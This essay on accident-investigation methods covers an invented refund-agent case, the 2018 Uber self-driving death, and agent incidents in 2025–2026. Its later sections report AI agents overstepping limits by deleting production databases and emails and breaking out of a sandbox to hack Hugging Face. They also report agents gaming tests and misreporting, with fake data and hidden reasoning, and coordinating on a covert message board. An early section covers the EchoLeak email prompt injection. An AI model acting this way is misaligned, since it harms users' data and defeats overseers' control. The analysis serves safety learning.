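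They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could make Copilot reveal private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The email is a contextual factor, and the scaffolding's failure to filter it is a system factor. The cognitive error is uncertain, because Copilot may not have distinguished the hidden text from a user's request, or it may have identified the text as malicious and complied anyway. These errors need different fixes, and the public advisories don't contain enough information to determine which one occurred.

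Copilot's written reasoning might settle the matter if investigators could trust it. Such reasoning can be very informative. During a test at OpenAI, for example, an agent wrote out its plan to cheat by skipping the tests its code was supposed to pass. But Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. They cite a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and gave reasons that did not mention the pattern. In a similar test in 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned planted hints in only about a quarter of the cases where it used them. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

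Training can make an agent's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's researchers found that when they penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it could learn to hide the reasoning and still cheat. Investigators should therefore check an agent's reasoning against other evidence. Where possible, they can run the same version of the agent again with one input changed. If Copilot stops leaking data when they remove the hidden text, that is much better evidence of the cause than anything it wrote about its reasons.

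Such a rerun needs the right model version, settings and logs, which may no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and that some customers could arrange for no storage at all. Even a developer with full access can be unsure what caused a failure. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause it.

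The framework also covers organisational causes less well than CAST does. It lists "excessive tool access" as a possible cause, but has no category for a manager's decision to grant that access or the budget reasons behind it.

### One invented case, analysed twice

The following case is invented. An online shop has a customer-service agent that can pay refunds of up to £100 without approval. On a Friday afternoon the shop recalls a faulty kettle, and an editor adds a sentence to the help page: "Customers may keep the kettle and receive a full refund." The agent checks this page whenever someone asks for a refund, and it applies the new sentence to every kettle the shop has ever sold. Word spreads on a bargain-hunting forum. On Monday morning an accountant notices that the agent has paid 6,000 wrong refunds, worth £240,000.

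An investigator who uses an event chain might write that the editor published an ambiguous sentence, the agent misapplied it, the weekend supervisor failed to notice and the shop lost its money. The editor and the supervisor are the people who could have broken this chain. The investigator would recommend that a colleague check every policy change and that supervisors look at a sample of refunds on each shift.

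An investigator using CAST starts with the safety limit that failed, which is that the shop must pay refunds only to customers entitled to them. She then examines everyone who had some control over the payments.

| Controller | Responsible for | Knew or believed | Feedback | Why it made sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | Accurate help pages | Did not know that the agent used the page | None about the agent's decisions | She wrote for human staff, who all knew about the recall |
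| Weekend supervisor | Keeping the service running | Believed the agent was working well | Waiting times and customer ratings, but no refund totals | Every figure on his screen was better than usual |
| Customer-service director | The agent's permissions | Believed that a £100 limit made large losses impossible | A monthly cost report | New human staff had the same limit, but each handled only thirty cases a day |
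| Developer's engineers | Detecting malfunctions | Knew the software but not the recall | Alerts for crashes and failed payments | Every payment went through, so they received no alert |

The analysis should also cover the agent, which took an unsafe control action of the second type by paying refunds to customers who were not entitled to them. To test whether the wording of the sentence contributed, an investigator could reword it to name the recalled model, give the agent the same requests, and see whether the wrong refunds stop. Nobody paused the payments over the weekend, which was an unsafe control action of the first type.

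The flaws in the structure are now visible. The shop limited each refund but not the total, although an agent can pay thousands in a weekend. The supervisor on duty at the weekend could not see the total, and the accountant, who could, did not work then. The editor was changing the agent's instructions without realizing it.

This leads to different points where people could have intervened. The director could have set a daily limit on payments, with a person's approval needed to go over it. The shop could have tested each change to the help page on old requests before the agent used it. The supervisor could have stopped the agent on Saturday if he had been able to see the refund total and pause payments. The first two measures don't depend on anyone being unusually alert on a Friday afternoon or during a quiet weekend shift.

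A careful investigator could have reached the same conclusions by extending the event chain back to the director's decision. But the event-chain method wouldn't have prompted them to do so, whereas CAST requires investigators to ask about every controller. The example was designed to show this difference, so it doesn't show how often the choice of method matters in real investigations.

### Hindsight and outcome bias

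On Friday afternoon, the editor's sentence would have looked like ordinary shop writing. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know that it happened, makes the sentence seem obviously dangerous to anyone who has read about the kettles.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people a description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked them to estimate the likelihood of four possible outcomes. People he had not told the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%. Those he had told that the British won gave it about 57%. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, and the bias remained.

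Outcome bias is slightly different, and means judging a decision by how things turned out, even when the risk was known beforehand. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in 1988 by asking students to rate a doctor's decision to go ahead with a heart operation. Every version of the description stated the same risk of death, but students rated the decision as worse when the patient died than when he survived. In the refund case, an investigator might call the same £100 limit reckless after a loss of £240,000 and sensible after a quiet year.

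Investigators have ways to counter both biases. HPOG's *Investigation Toolkit* tells them to walk through the sequence at the scene, note what people could and could not see from where they were, and record what they knew and what they were trying to achieve. In *They Should Have …*, a chapter of *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker warns against phrases such as "they failed to" and "if only they had", which describe something that did not happen and so cannot explain the actual events.

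That advice needs some care here, because identifying an intervention point means making a claim about what could have happened. Investigators can reasonably say that a daily limit would have stopped the refunds, but this does not explain why the director did not set one.

Investigators should still ask awkward questions. CSRA points out in its interview guidance that actively trying not to blame anyone is also a bias, since it can lead an interviewer to skip questions about people. It suggests asking a colleague for a second opinion. Fischhoff's result suggests a stricter precaution, because people could not ignore the outcome even when he asked them to. An investigator could show the editor's sentence to several people who have not heard about the refunds and ask whether they see a problem with it.

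### Whether different analysts find the same causes

Investigators can disagree about causes even when they have plenty of evidence. In 2006 an airliner and a business jet collided over the Amazon, killing 154 people. MIT OpenCourseWare suggests the accident as a student exercise because Brazil and the US NTSB both investigated it and reached different conclusions. The Brazilian investigators faulted both the business jet's pilots and air traffic control, whereas the NTSB emphasized air traffic control. The jet's pilots were American and the controllers were Brazilian, so national loyalties may have influenced the findings.

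Researchers have tested more directly whether people using HFACS classify the same incident in the same way, with mixed results. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) had air traffic controllers classify incidents with an Australian military version of HFACS and judged the agreement between them too low. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015) reviewed the published studies and found acceptable agreement in most of them, but Wiegmann and Shappell were reviewing a system they had created.

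These studies test whether people put the same causes into the same categories. Analysts would probably find it harder to agree on a full CAST analysis, because they must also decide which controllers to include. In the refund case, one analyst might leave out the agent's developer and another might add the consumer regulator. Two analysts who work separately and then compare their diagrams can at least see which causes depend on such choices. If both identify the missing limit on total refunds, the shop has good reason to fix that first.

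## The 2018 Uber test-car death, step by step

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph speed limit, outside a crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and software to the car, a Volvo XC90. Rafaela Vasquez, a 44-year-old Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

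Investigators had unusually good evidence. The car's computers logged what the software detected and planned, a camera filmed Vasquez, and police obtained records from the video services on her phone. Most of the details below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The first public account was much less reliable. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief said it would have been difficult to avoid, whether a person or a computer was driving. She had seen the dashboard video, in which Herzberg emerges from darkness about two seconds before impact. But the camera showed far less than a person would have seen. NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her. In a police test, an officer driving the car could see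 a stand-in from 637 feet away, although he or she was moving at only 5 mph and knew someone would be there. The police later called the crash "entirely avoidable".

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
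| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as "other", an unknown object, and predicts that she will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle and makes the same two predictions in turn | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as "other", now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
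| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | Disengages when Vasquez takes the wheel | Begins to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The software detected Herzberg early enough but could not work out where she was going. It needed at least two positions of the same object to do that, but it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Each time it reclassified Herzberg from "vehicle" to "other", or from "other" to "bicycle", it treated her as a new object and assumed that she was standing still. If it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, it assumed that she would follow her lane. Under both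 assumptions she would stay out of the car's path, though she was walking towards its lane the whole time.

The software could recognise pedestrians, but Uber had not designed it to account for them crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian for long enough to track their movement, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

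Uber had also limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take more braking than these limits allowed. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked for a false alarm and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over in the meantime, but the car gave no signal that the second had begun. If the software could still avoid the collision after that second, it braked as hard as Uber allowed. If it couldn't, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

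By Uber's definition, an emergency already needed more braking than the software could use. A second later, the car would be much closer and would usually need to brake even harder. Unless the hazard had moved away or been a false alarm, the software would therefore calculate that it could not avoid the collision and leave the hard braking to the operator.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows that braking fully as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have prevented the collision or made it much slower. The car was then travelling at 43 mph and was about 73 feet from the point of impact. Police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 68 feet once the brakes were fully on. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit Herzberg. If Uber had removed only the one-second delay and kept its other limits,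 the car would probably still have been doing more than 30 mph at impact. Macrae cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to get clear, which takes about half a second at an ordinary pace.

An earlier alert might not have been enough either. About nineteen minutes before the crash, the car warned Vasquez that the self-driving system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had needed as long this time, an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late, and the software would have had to recognise the danger sooner or brake by itself.

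An attentive operator would have had more time. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, when Herzberg was about 243 feet ahead. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond. This was the operator's intervention window, the time between the first usable sign of trouble and the last moment when action would still prevent the harm. The estimate is cautious because it leaves out the extra time a braking car would take to reach her.

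### The people who could have acted earlier

Uber's software had no way to expect pedestrians to cross away from crosswalks, though its designers could have planned for them. The company knew about this hazard. It trained operators on a closed course where some of the motorised dummies represented jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered real ones. Uber's cars had driven this test route about 50,000 times.

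The engineers also disabled a safeguard that Volvo had built into the XC90. The car could warn its driver of a collision and brake automatically, but this system was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo had made it possible to switch the system off, and both companies had a technical reason for doing so. The Uber and Volvo radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Uber had no equivalent system, because its own software would not brake hard to soften a collision.

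Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with small variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo sells the system, and its simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about the top speed at which the system could respond to a pedestrian. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested a real XC90 with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. Volvo and Uber made their two systems work together by December 2018, so they could have solved the technical conflict before testing on public roads.

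In September and October 2017, Uber's managers cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Until then, a second person in the passenger seat had used a laptop to record unusual events. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet that the remaining operator could use, and the change let the company put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including Cruise, used two operators. Uber's spokesman said the second person had been there for data, not safety. Some employees had reportedly warned managers that a person working alone would find it harder to stay alert. The NTSB, however, considered the second operator a layer of safety, because that person could also spot a hazard or remind the driver to watch the road.

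Uber could also have found out that Vasquez wasn't watching the road. Every test car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators, so they could probably have checked a short sample of every operator's recordings regularly. Uber relied on colleagues to report one another, but once operators worked alone, nobody else was in the car to see them using a phone.

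There is no evidence that anyone reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. None of these measures would have shown whether she was watching the road. More than 23 minutes before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel about a third of a mile. An automatic monitor could have detected this and alerted her or a supervisor long before Herzberg stepped into the road.

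Someone at Uber needed to look at all these decisions together, but the group, which employed more than 1,000 people, had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations handled safety on top of the usual job and had no experience in safety management. Macrae notes that Uber could put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests. Uber's executives knew the software was unfinished, which was why they had operators in the cars. They could have appointed a safety manager and required the track tests.

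Operators could stop their own car by braking, steering or pressing a knob. According to Macrae, though, neither they nor other staff could halt the testing programme if they saw a wider danger. An operator who thought working alone was unsafe could complain to a manager or refuse to drive, but the other cars would still go out. Macrae also cites press reports that Uber was sometimes slow to act on safety concerns.

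Arizona could have set conditions before testing began. Companies needed no permit to test with a person in the car, and the state did not ask how they would keep that person attentive. Macrae writes that Uber chose Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California revoked the company's licences for breaking that state's rules. Arizona's officials therefore had a public warning about Uber. On 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash, the governor issued a new order on self-driving cars, but it still set no specific safety requirements for tests with someone on board. Eight days after the crash, he had Uber's testing suspended, which shows that the state was able to intervene.

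California required developers to apply for a permit and train their operators. The NTSB recommended a similar review for Arizona but acknowledged that no comprehensive study had examined whether such state rules work. Federal oversight was weaker. NHTSA invited developers to submit a safety self-assessment but did not require one or evaluate those it received. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California.

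The city of Tempe played a smaller part in the crash. A brick pattern in the median looked like a footpath leading to where Herzberg crossed, though signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The city replaced the bricks with rocks afterward. It had little reason to do so before, since the ten-year crash record for that stretch showed no pedestrian deaths or injuries.

Many of these decisions look reasonable if some other safeguard is working. The engineers could suppress braking because an operator would be watching. Managers could remove one operator because the tablet had made the work easier. Supervisors could leave the recordings unwatched because colleagues would report bad behaviour. Nobody was responsible for checking whether these assumptions could all be true at once.

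### How Macrae derived his five domains

Macrae wanted a general account of where the risks in such systems come from. He found his 48 reports by searching the NTSB's files, Uber's websites and reputable news outlets. They included official findings, company documents and long news articles. The articles included interviews with current and former staff, so he could cover complaints missing from the official findings.

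He then used constant comparative analysis. He labelled everything in each report that was relevant to the crash, such as a missing alert or a rule about phones, and combined similar labels into a smaller number of broader concepts. He alternated between these two steps until the concepts covered all the patterns of failure in the reports. Existing theories of accidents also guided him, so the concepts reflect earlier research as well as the reports.

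The result is his SOTEC framework. The facts of the crash can illustrate each of its five domains:

- **Structural** risks lie in how the parts of a whole system fit together. Uber's software left emergencies to an operator, but nothing in the car made sure that the operator was watching.
- **Organisational** risks lie in how a company arranges and supervises its work. Uber had no safety manager, and supervisors rarely checked the recordings.
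- **Technological** risks lie in the machine itself, such as software that discards the path of an object when it changes the classification.
- **Epistemic** risks concern what people know and how they could find out. Uber had recordings of inattentive operators but did not use them to learn how common the problem was.
- **Cultural** risks lie in shared habits and priorities. Some drivers reportedly felt pressure to cover as many miles as possible.

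Many facts fit more than one domain. The cut to one operator was an organisational decision, but the new tablet made it possible, and the wish to run more cars seems to reflect Uber's priorities. The framework is therefore most useful as a list of places to look. An investigator who has found only technological causes can see that there are four other kinds to check.

### What a single crash can support

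One well-documented case can show that something is possible. The Tempe log shows that software can detect a person for more than five seconds and never predict her path, which a manager might have doubted before the crash. The case also supports claims about what would have changed the outcome, when people have tested them. The Volvo simulations and the Thatcham test are much better evidence than a general feeling that more safeguards would have helped.

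Claims about the organisation are harder to test. Nobody can know whether Herzberg would have survived if Uber had had a safety manager in March 2018. A competent one would plausibly have questioned the combination of suppressed braking and a lone operator, but might also have lost the argument. The case also doesn't show how often operators at other companies looked away, or whether Uber's cars were more dangerous per mile than its competitors'.

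The crash also cannot confirm Macrae's framework, because he built its five domains from the reports on the crash, so they were bound to fit. A better test would be to apply them to a different failure and see whether investigators find causes they would miss with other methods.

Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, reanalysed the same crash with a different method and warned about the limits of such work. Accident studies usually rely mainly on the official report, so they may lack anything its investigators could not obtain. Appicharla also lists hindsight and outcome bias as limits. Both reanalyses rely on the NTSB's report, so any agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

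Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". Hindsight is a serious concern with that judgment, but some of the evidence dates from before the crash. Uber had already caught 18 operators using phones, trained its staff for jaywalkers and reportedly heard warnings about working alone. Although nobody could have predicted the night or the place, managers had the information to predict that an operator would sometimes be looking at a phone when a pedestrian crossed the road.

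### The official cause and the criminal case

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the self-driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also named three contributing failures at Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

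The NTSB does not assign blame, although this order can give the impression that Vasquez was mostly to blame and that the rest was background. US law also keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. Its six recommendations better show where it thought change was needed. All went to organisations: two each to NHTSA and Arizona, one to the national association of motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber.

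The local prosecutor's office, in Maricopa County, stepped aside from the criminal case because it had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. Prosecutors in neighbouring Yavapai County took over and announced in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB finished its report, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. They recommended further investigation of Vasquez. The decision on Uber concerned only criminal liability, so it did not settle whether the company owed anyone compensation.

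Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which means causing a death through criminal carelessness. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the court sentenced her to three years' probation. She accepted criminal responsibility for putting someone in danger, but because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided how much of the death was her fault and how much was Uber's.

The case for holding her responsible is strong. Watching the road was her main task, and she had completed three weeks of training that covered jaywalkers and the ban on phones. She chose to start a television programme on her phone, and it streamed for the entire trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. The recordings don't show the screen, so they don't prove what she was looking at each time.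 But she told investigators that the phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, and the video and the tablet's data contradicted her. If she had been watching the road, she would have had enough time to prevent the death.

Uber still gave Vasquez a job that people do badly. The NTSB concluded from decades of research that people are very bad at monitoring automation for rare failures, and that they get worse as the automation improves. Vasquez had driven the same route in self-driving mode 73 times. These conditions explain why attention drifts, though they do not excuse streaming a television programme. Uber could have planned for the drift, since it controlled the braking software, the number of people in the car and how the cameras were used.

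Some writers use the case as an example of a moral crumple zone, in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. The term fits only partly, because Vasquez had a clear view and working brakes. But punishing her could not have fixed the software, restored the second operator or made anyone watch the recordings. Uber had already dismissed nine operators for using their phones, but Vasquez still used hers.

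## Software agents that acted beyond their instructions, 2025 and 2026

In Tempe, an attentive operator would have had a few seconds to act. Someone using a software agent can have less time, because the agent may delete a database before anyone has read what it is doing. But the people in charge can also have much more. In 2026, staff at OpenAI saw the first signs of trouble more than six weeks before the company's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

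Four of the seven cases in this section come from ordinary use and three from tests of hacking ability. Most of the evidence comes from people or companies with a stake in how the case is told, such as a customer who lost data or the company that sold the tool. They know things that outsiders don't, but they also choose what to leave out.

### Replit: a freeze that existed only as text

Lemkin had asked Replit's agent to build an app around a database of business contacts. Huang writes that Lemkin set limits and put the key ones in capital letters. The agent could still reach the live data through Replit's shared database.

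On the ninth day, during the freeze, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives. Lemkin had apparently seen warnings, since he wrote on 18 July 2025, in posts that LatestLY reproduced, that the agent "went rogue again". According to NDTV, he also accused it of hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports. He therefore had reasons to distrust the agent, though perhaps not to expect a deletion. He learned of the deletion only after it was complete, as Wang and colleagues point out, so he could not interrupt it.

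Lemkin later posted that a rollback had worked, although the agent had said it was impossible. A user who believed the agent could have given up on recoverable data and missed the last chance to intervene.

Masad accepted responsibility on Replit's behalf, writing that the deletion "should never be possible", and promised an investigation into what had happened. According to Fortune, he announced separate databases, better rollback and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking live code. The separate databases would protect customers even if an agent ignored another freeze.

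### Kiro: an agent with an engineer's access

Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was involved in a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business. There are two accounts of what went wrong.

In Wang and colleagues' account, an engineer assigned Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems, and took a service offline for about 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*.

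Amazon attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the outage affected only a tool that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. AWS told TechRadar that the region was one of its two in mainland China (*Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*). Amazon calls the outage brief but doesn't say how long it lasted. It received no customer inquiries about the outage. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS.

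The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. The misconfigured role explains how Kiro was able to delete a live environment, but not why it did so when its task was to fix a bug. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, but an engineer might have hesitated first. That is a good reason to give an agent less access than the engineer who runs it.

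According to AWS, Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, and users configure what it may do. In its statement, Amazon does not explain whether the engineer approved the deletion, changed the default setting or saw the plan. It is therefore unclear when a person could first have noticed the problem, or who stopped it. The service came back, and Amazon mentions no lost data.

Amazon blamed the user, one of its own engineers. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* quotes the company as saying the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". But Amazon had also built the agent, employed the engineer and run the service, and could have prevented the outage in any of these roles. Afterwards it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Wang and colleagues say a two-person rule already existed. If so, the engineer's role may have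 been exempt from it.

### PocketOS: nine seconds to delete, two days to recover

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, the company lost its live database. Its founder, Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a detailed and very angry account he wrote while still trying to get the data back.

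The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it found mismatched login details. It searched for an access key, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions across his whole Railway account.

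A single command took nine seconds to delete the volume holding the live data, apparently along with its backups. Railway's system required no confirmation, so Crane could notice the deletion only after it was complete. He contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than thirty hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Meanwhile, customers were arriving to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping his clients reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

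Railway recovered the database, as Abdelwahab reported on the company's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane's post leaves the impression that three months of data were permanently lost, so anyone who cites the case from his post alone will overstate the permanent loss, though not the disruption.

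Crane and Railway also disagree about the key. Crane complains that every Railway key had full power over an account. Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed, but concedes that the process for creating a key did not make the choice obvious. Whichever version is right, someone could have intervened when Crane created the key, long before the agent started work.

Railway also decided how deletion would work. A person who deleted the same volume through its website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the route the agent used deleted the volume at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route. The agent could still make the same mistake in nine seconds, but its user would have two days to notice.

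Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and says his company would never have stored the key if it had known what the key could do. Railway's chief executive replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Abdelwahab admits weaknesses in the product, but stresses that the agent bypassed protections Railway had already built.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy, and it listed the rules it had broken. This account, which Crane treats as a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, as is the apology from Replit's agent. The list of rules is better evidence because Crane could compare it with Cursor's published instructions and his own project's settings, and he found it consistent with both.

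### OpenClaw: a stop command that did not work

Summer Yue is a director of alignment at Meta, where her job is to make AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026 she asked the software agent OpenClaw to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The agent had access to the account and could delete messages without further approval. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of them.

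Yue had tried the same task on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble, but her real inbox was much larger. When a conversation grows too long for a model to process at once, the software replaces earlier parts with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Yue thinks her instruction to wait was lost in that step, but she is not certain that this was the only cause. She had deleted all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one.

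Unlike Lemkin and Crane, she could see the harm as it happened. She sent the agent commands from her phone, beginning with "do not do that". When they failed, she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and "killed all the processes on the host", according to a message of hers quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

Someone replied on X that the single word "stop" would have halted OpenClaw. PC Gamer found from her screenshots that she had tried several variations but never the word by itself. If the reply was correct, the agent had a stop command that its user did not know about. A command that works only in one exact form is a poor safeguard, because people in a hurry type whatever comes to mind.

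PC Gamer also said the story might not be real, since it rests on Yue's own posts and screenshots. It would be odd for a safety researcher to invent a story that made her look careless. Neither PC Gamer nor Windows Central reports whether she recovered the emails.

Yue accepted responsibility and called it a "rookie mistake". The agent also apologised and said it had saved a rule to get her approval in future. A saved rule may survive compaction better than a chat message, but it is still text that the agent can fail to follow. Removing the agent's permission to delete would be safer.

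### Hugging Face: six weeks of warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find a weakness in a given program and exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's August technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. But the agents could reach Artifactory, a service inside OpenAI's network that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection.

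OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. The test also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products, and without the monitors that check agents' written reasoning.

Agents began using Artifactory as a message board to leave one another notes. They also exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that users of Hugging Face had exposed. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data, and the agents expected it to hold material that would help them pass the test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its servers, copied four private code repositories and took more credentials.

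Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The attack could not improve the agents' scores. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these. Many of the agents had already cheated to get the hidden text, and working out how took them under four hours, according to a summary of the outside investigation (Greenblatt, 2026). But agents had read a public description of the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had found the text. They spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's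 version of the scorer did not have.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene.

| Date in 2026 | What staff could see | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
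| 5 July | An outage of Artifactory, and evidence that agents had taken administrator control of it | Took the service offline, withdrew credentials and blocked known flaws; restarted hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public announcement of a break-in | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials | Stopped the test, found the link to Hugging Face and informed the company |

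The alert on 27 June was probably the best chance to intervene. Responders had identified the test and knew that the agents were using an unapproved channel. They could have stopped the test two weeks before the agents first broke into Hugging Face.

On 5 July, OpenAI had even stronger evidence and did act, but it treated the problem as a security flaw in one service. The agents still had impossible tasks and still tended to look for ways around them. They had a new message board running the day after the tests resumed.

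The on-call staff may not have known what another team had seen in May, and strange behaviour is normal in a test of hacking, so it would be easy to judge them too harshly in hindsight. OpenAI seems undecided about how much blame to accept. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, whereas its summary says "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

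OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident. An alert would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test, and nobody stopped it on 27 June.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to the agents concerned its own network, not Hugging Face. The agents had turned to that network after 13 July, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion into its systems and replaced some of the stolen credentials. It had also found traces of OpenAI's Artifactory service, so it might eventually have identified the source itself.

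To stop the agents, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped another version.

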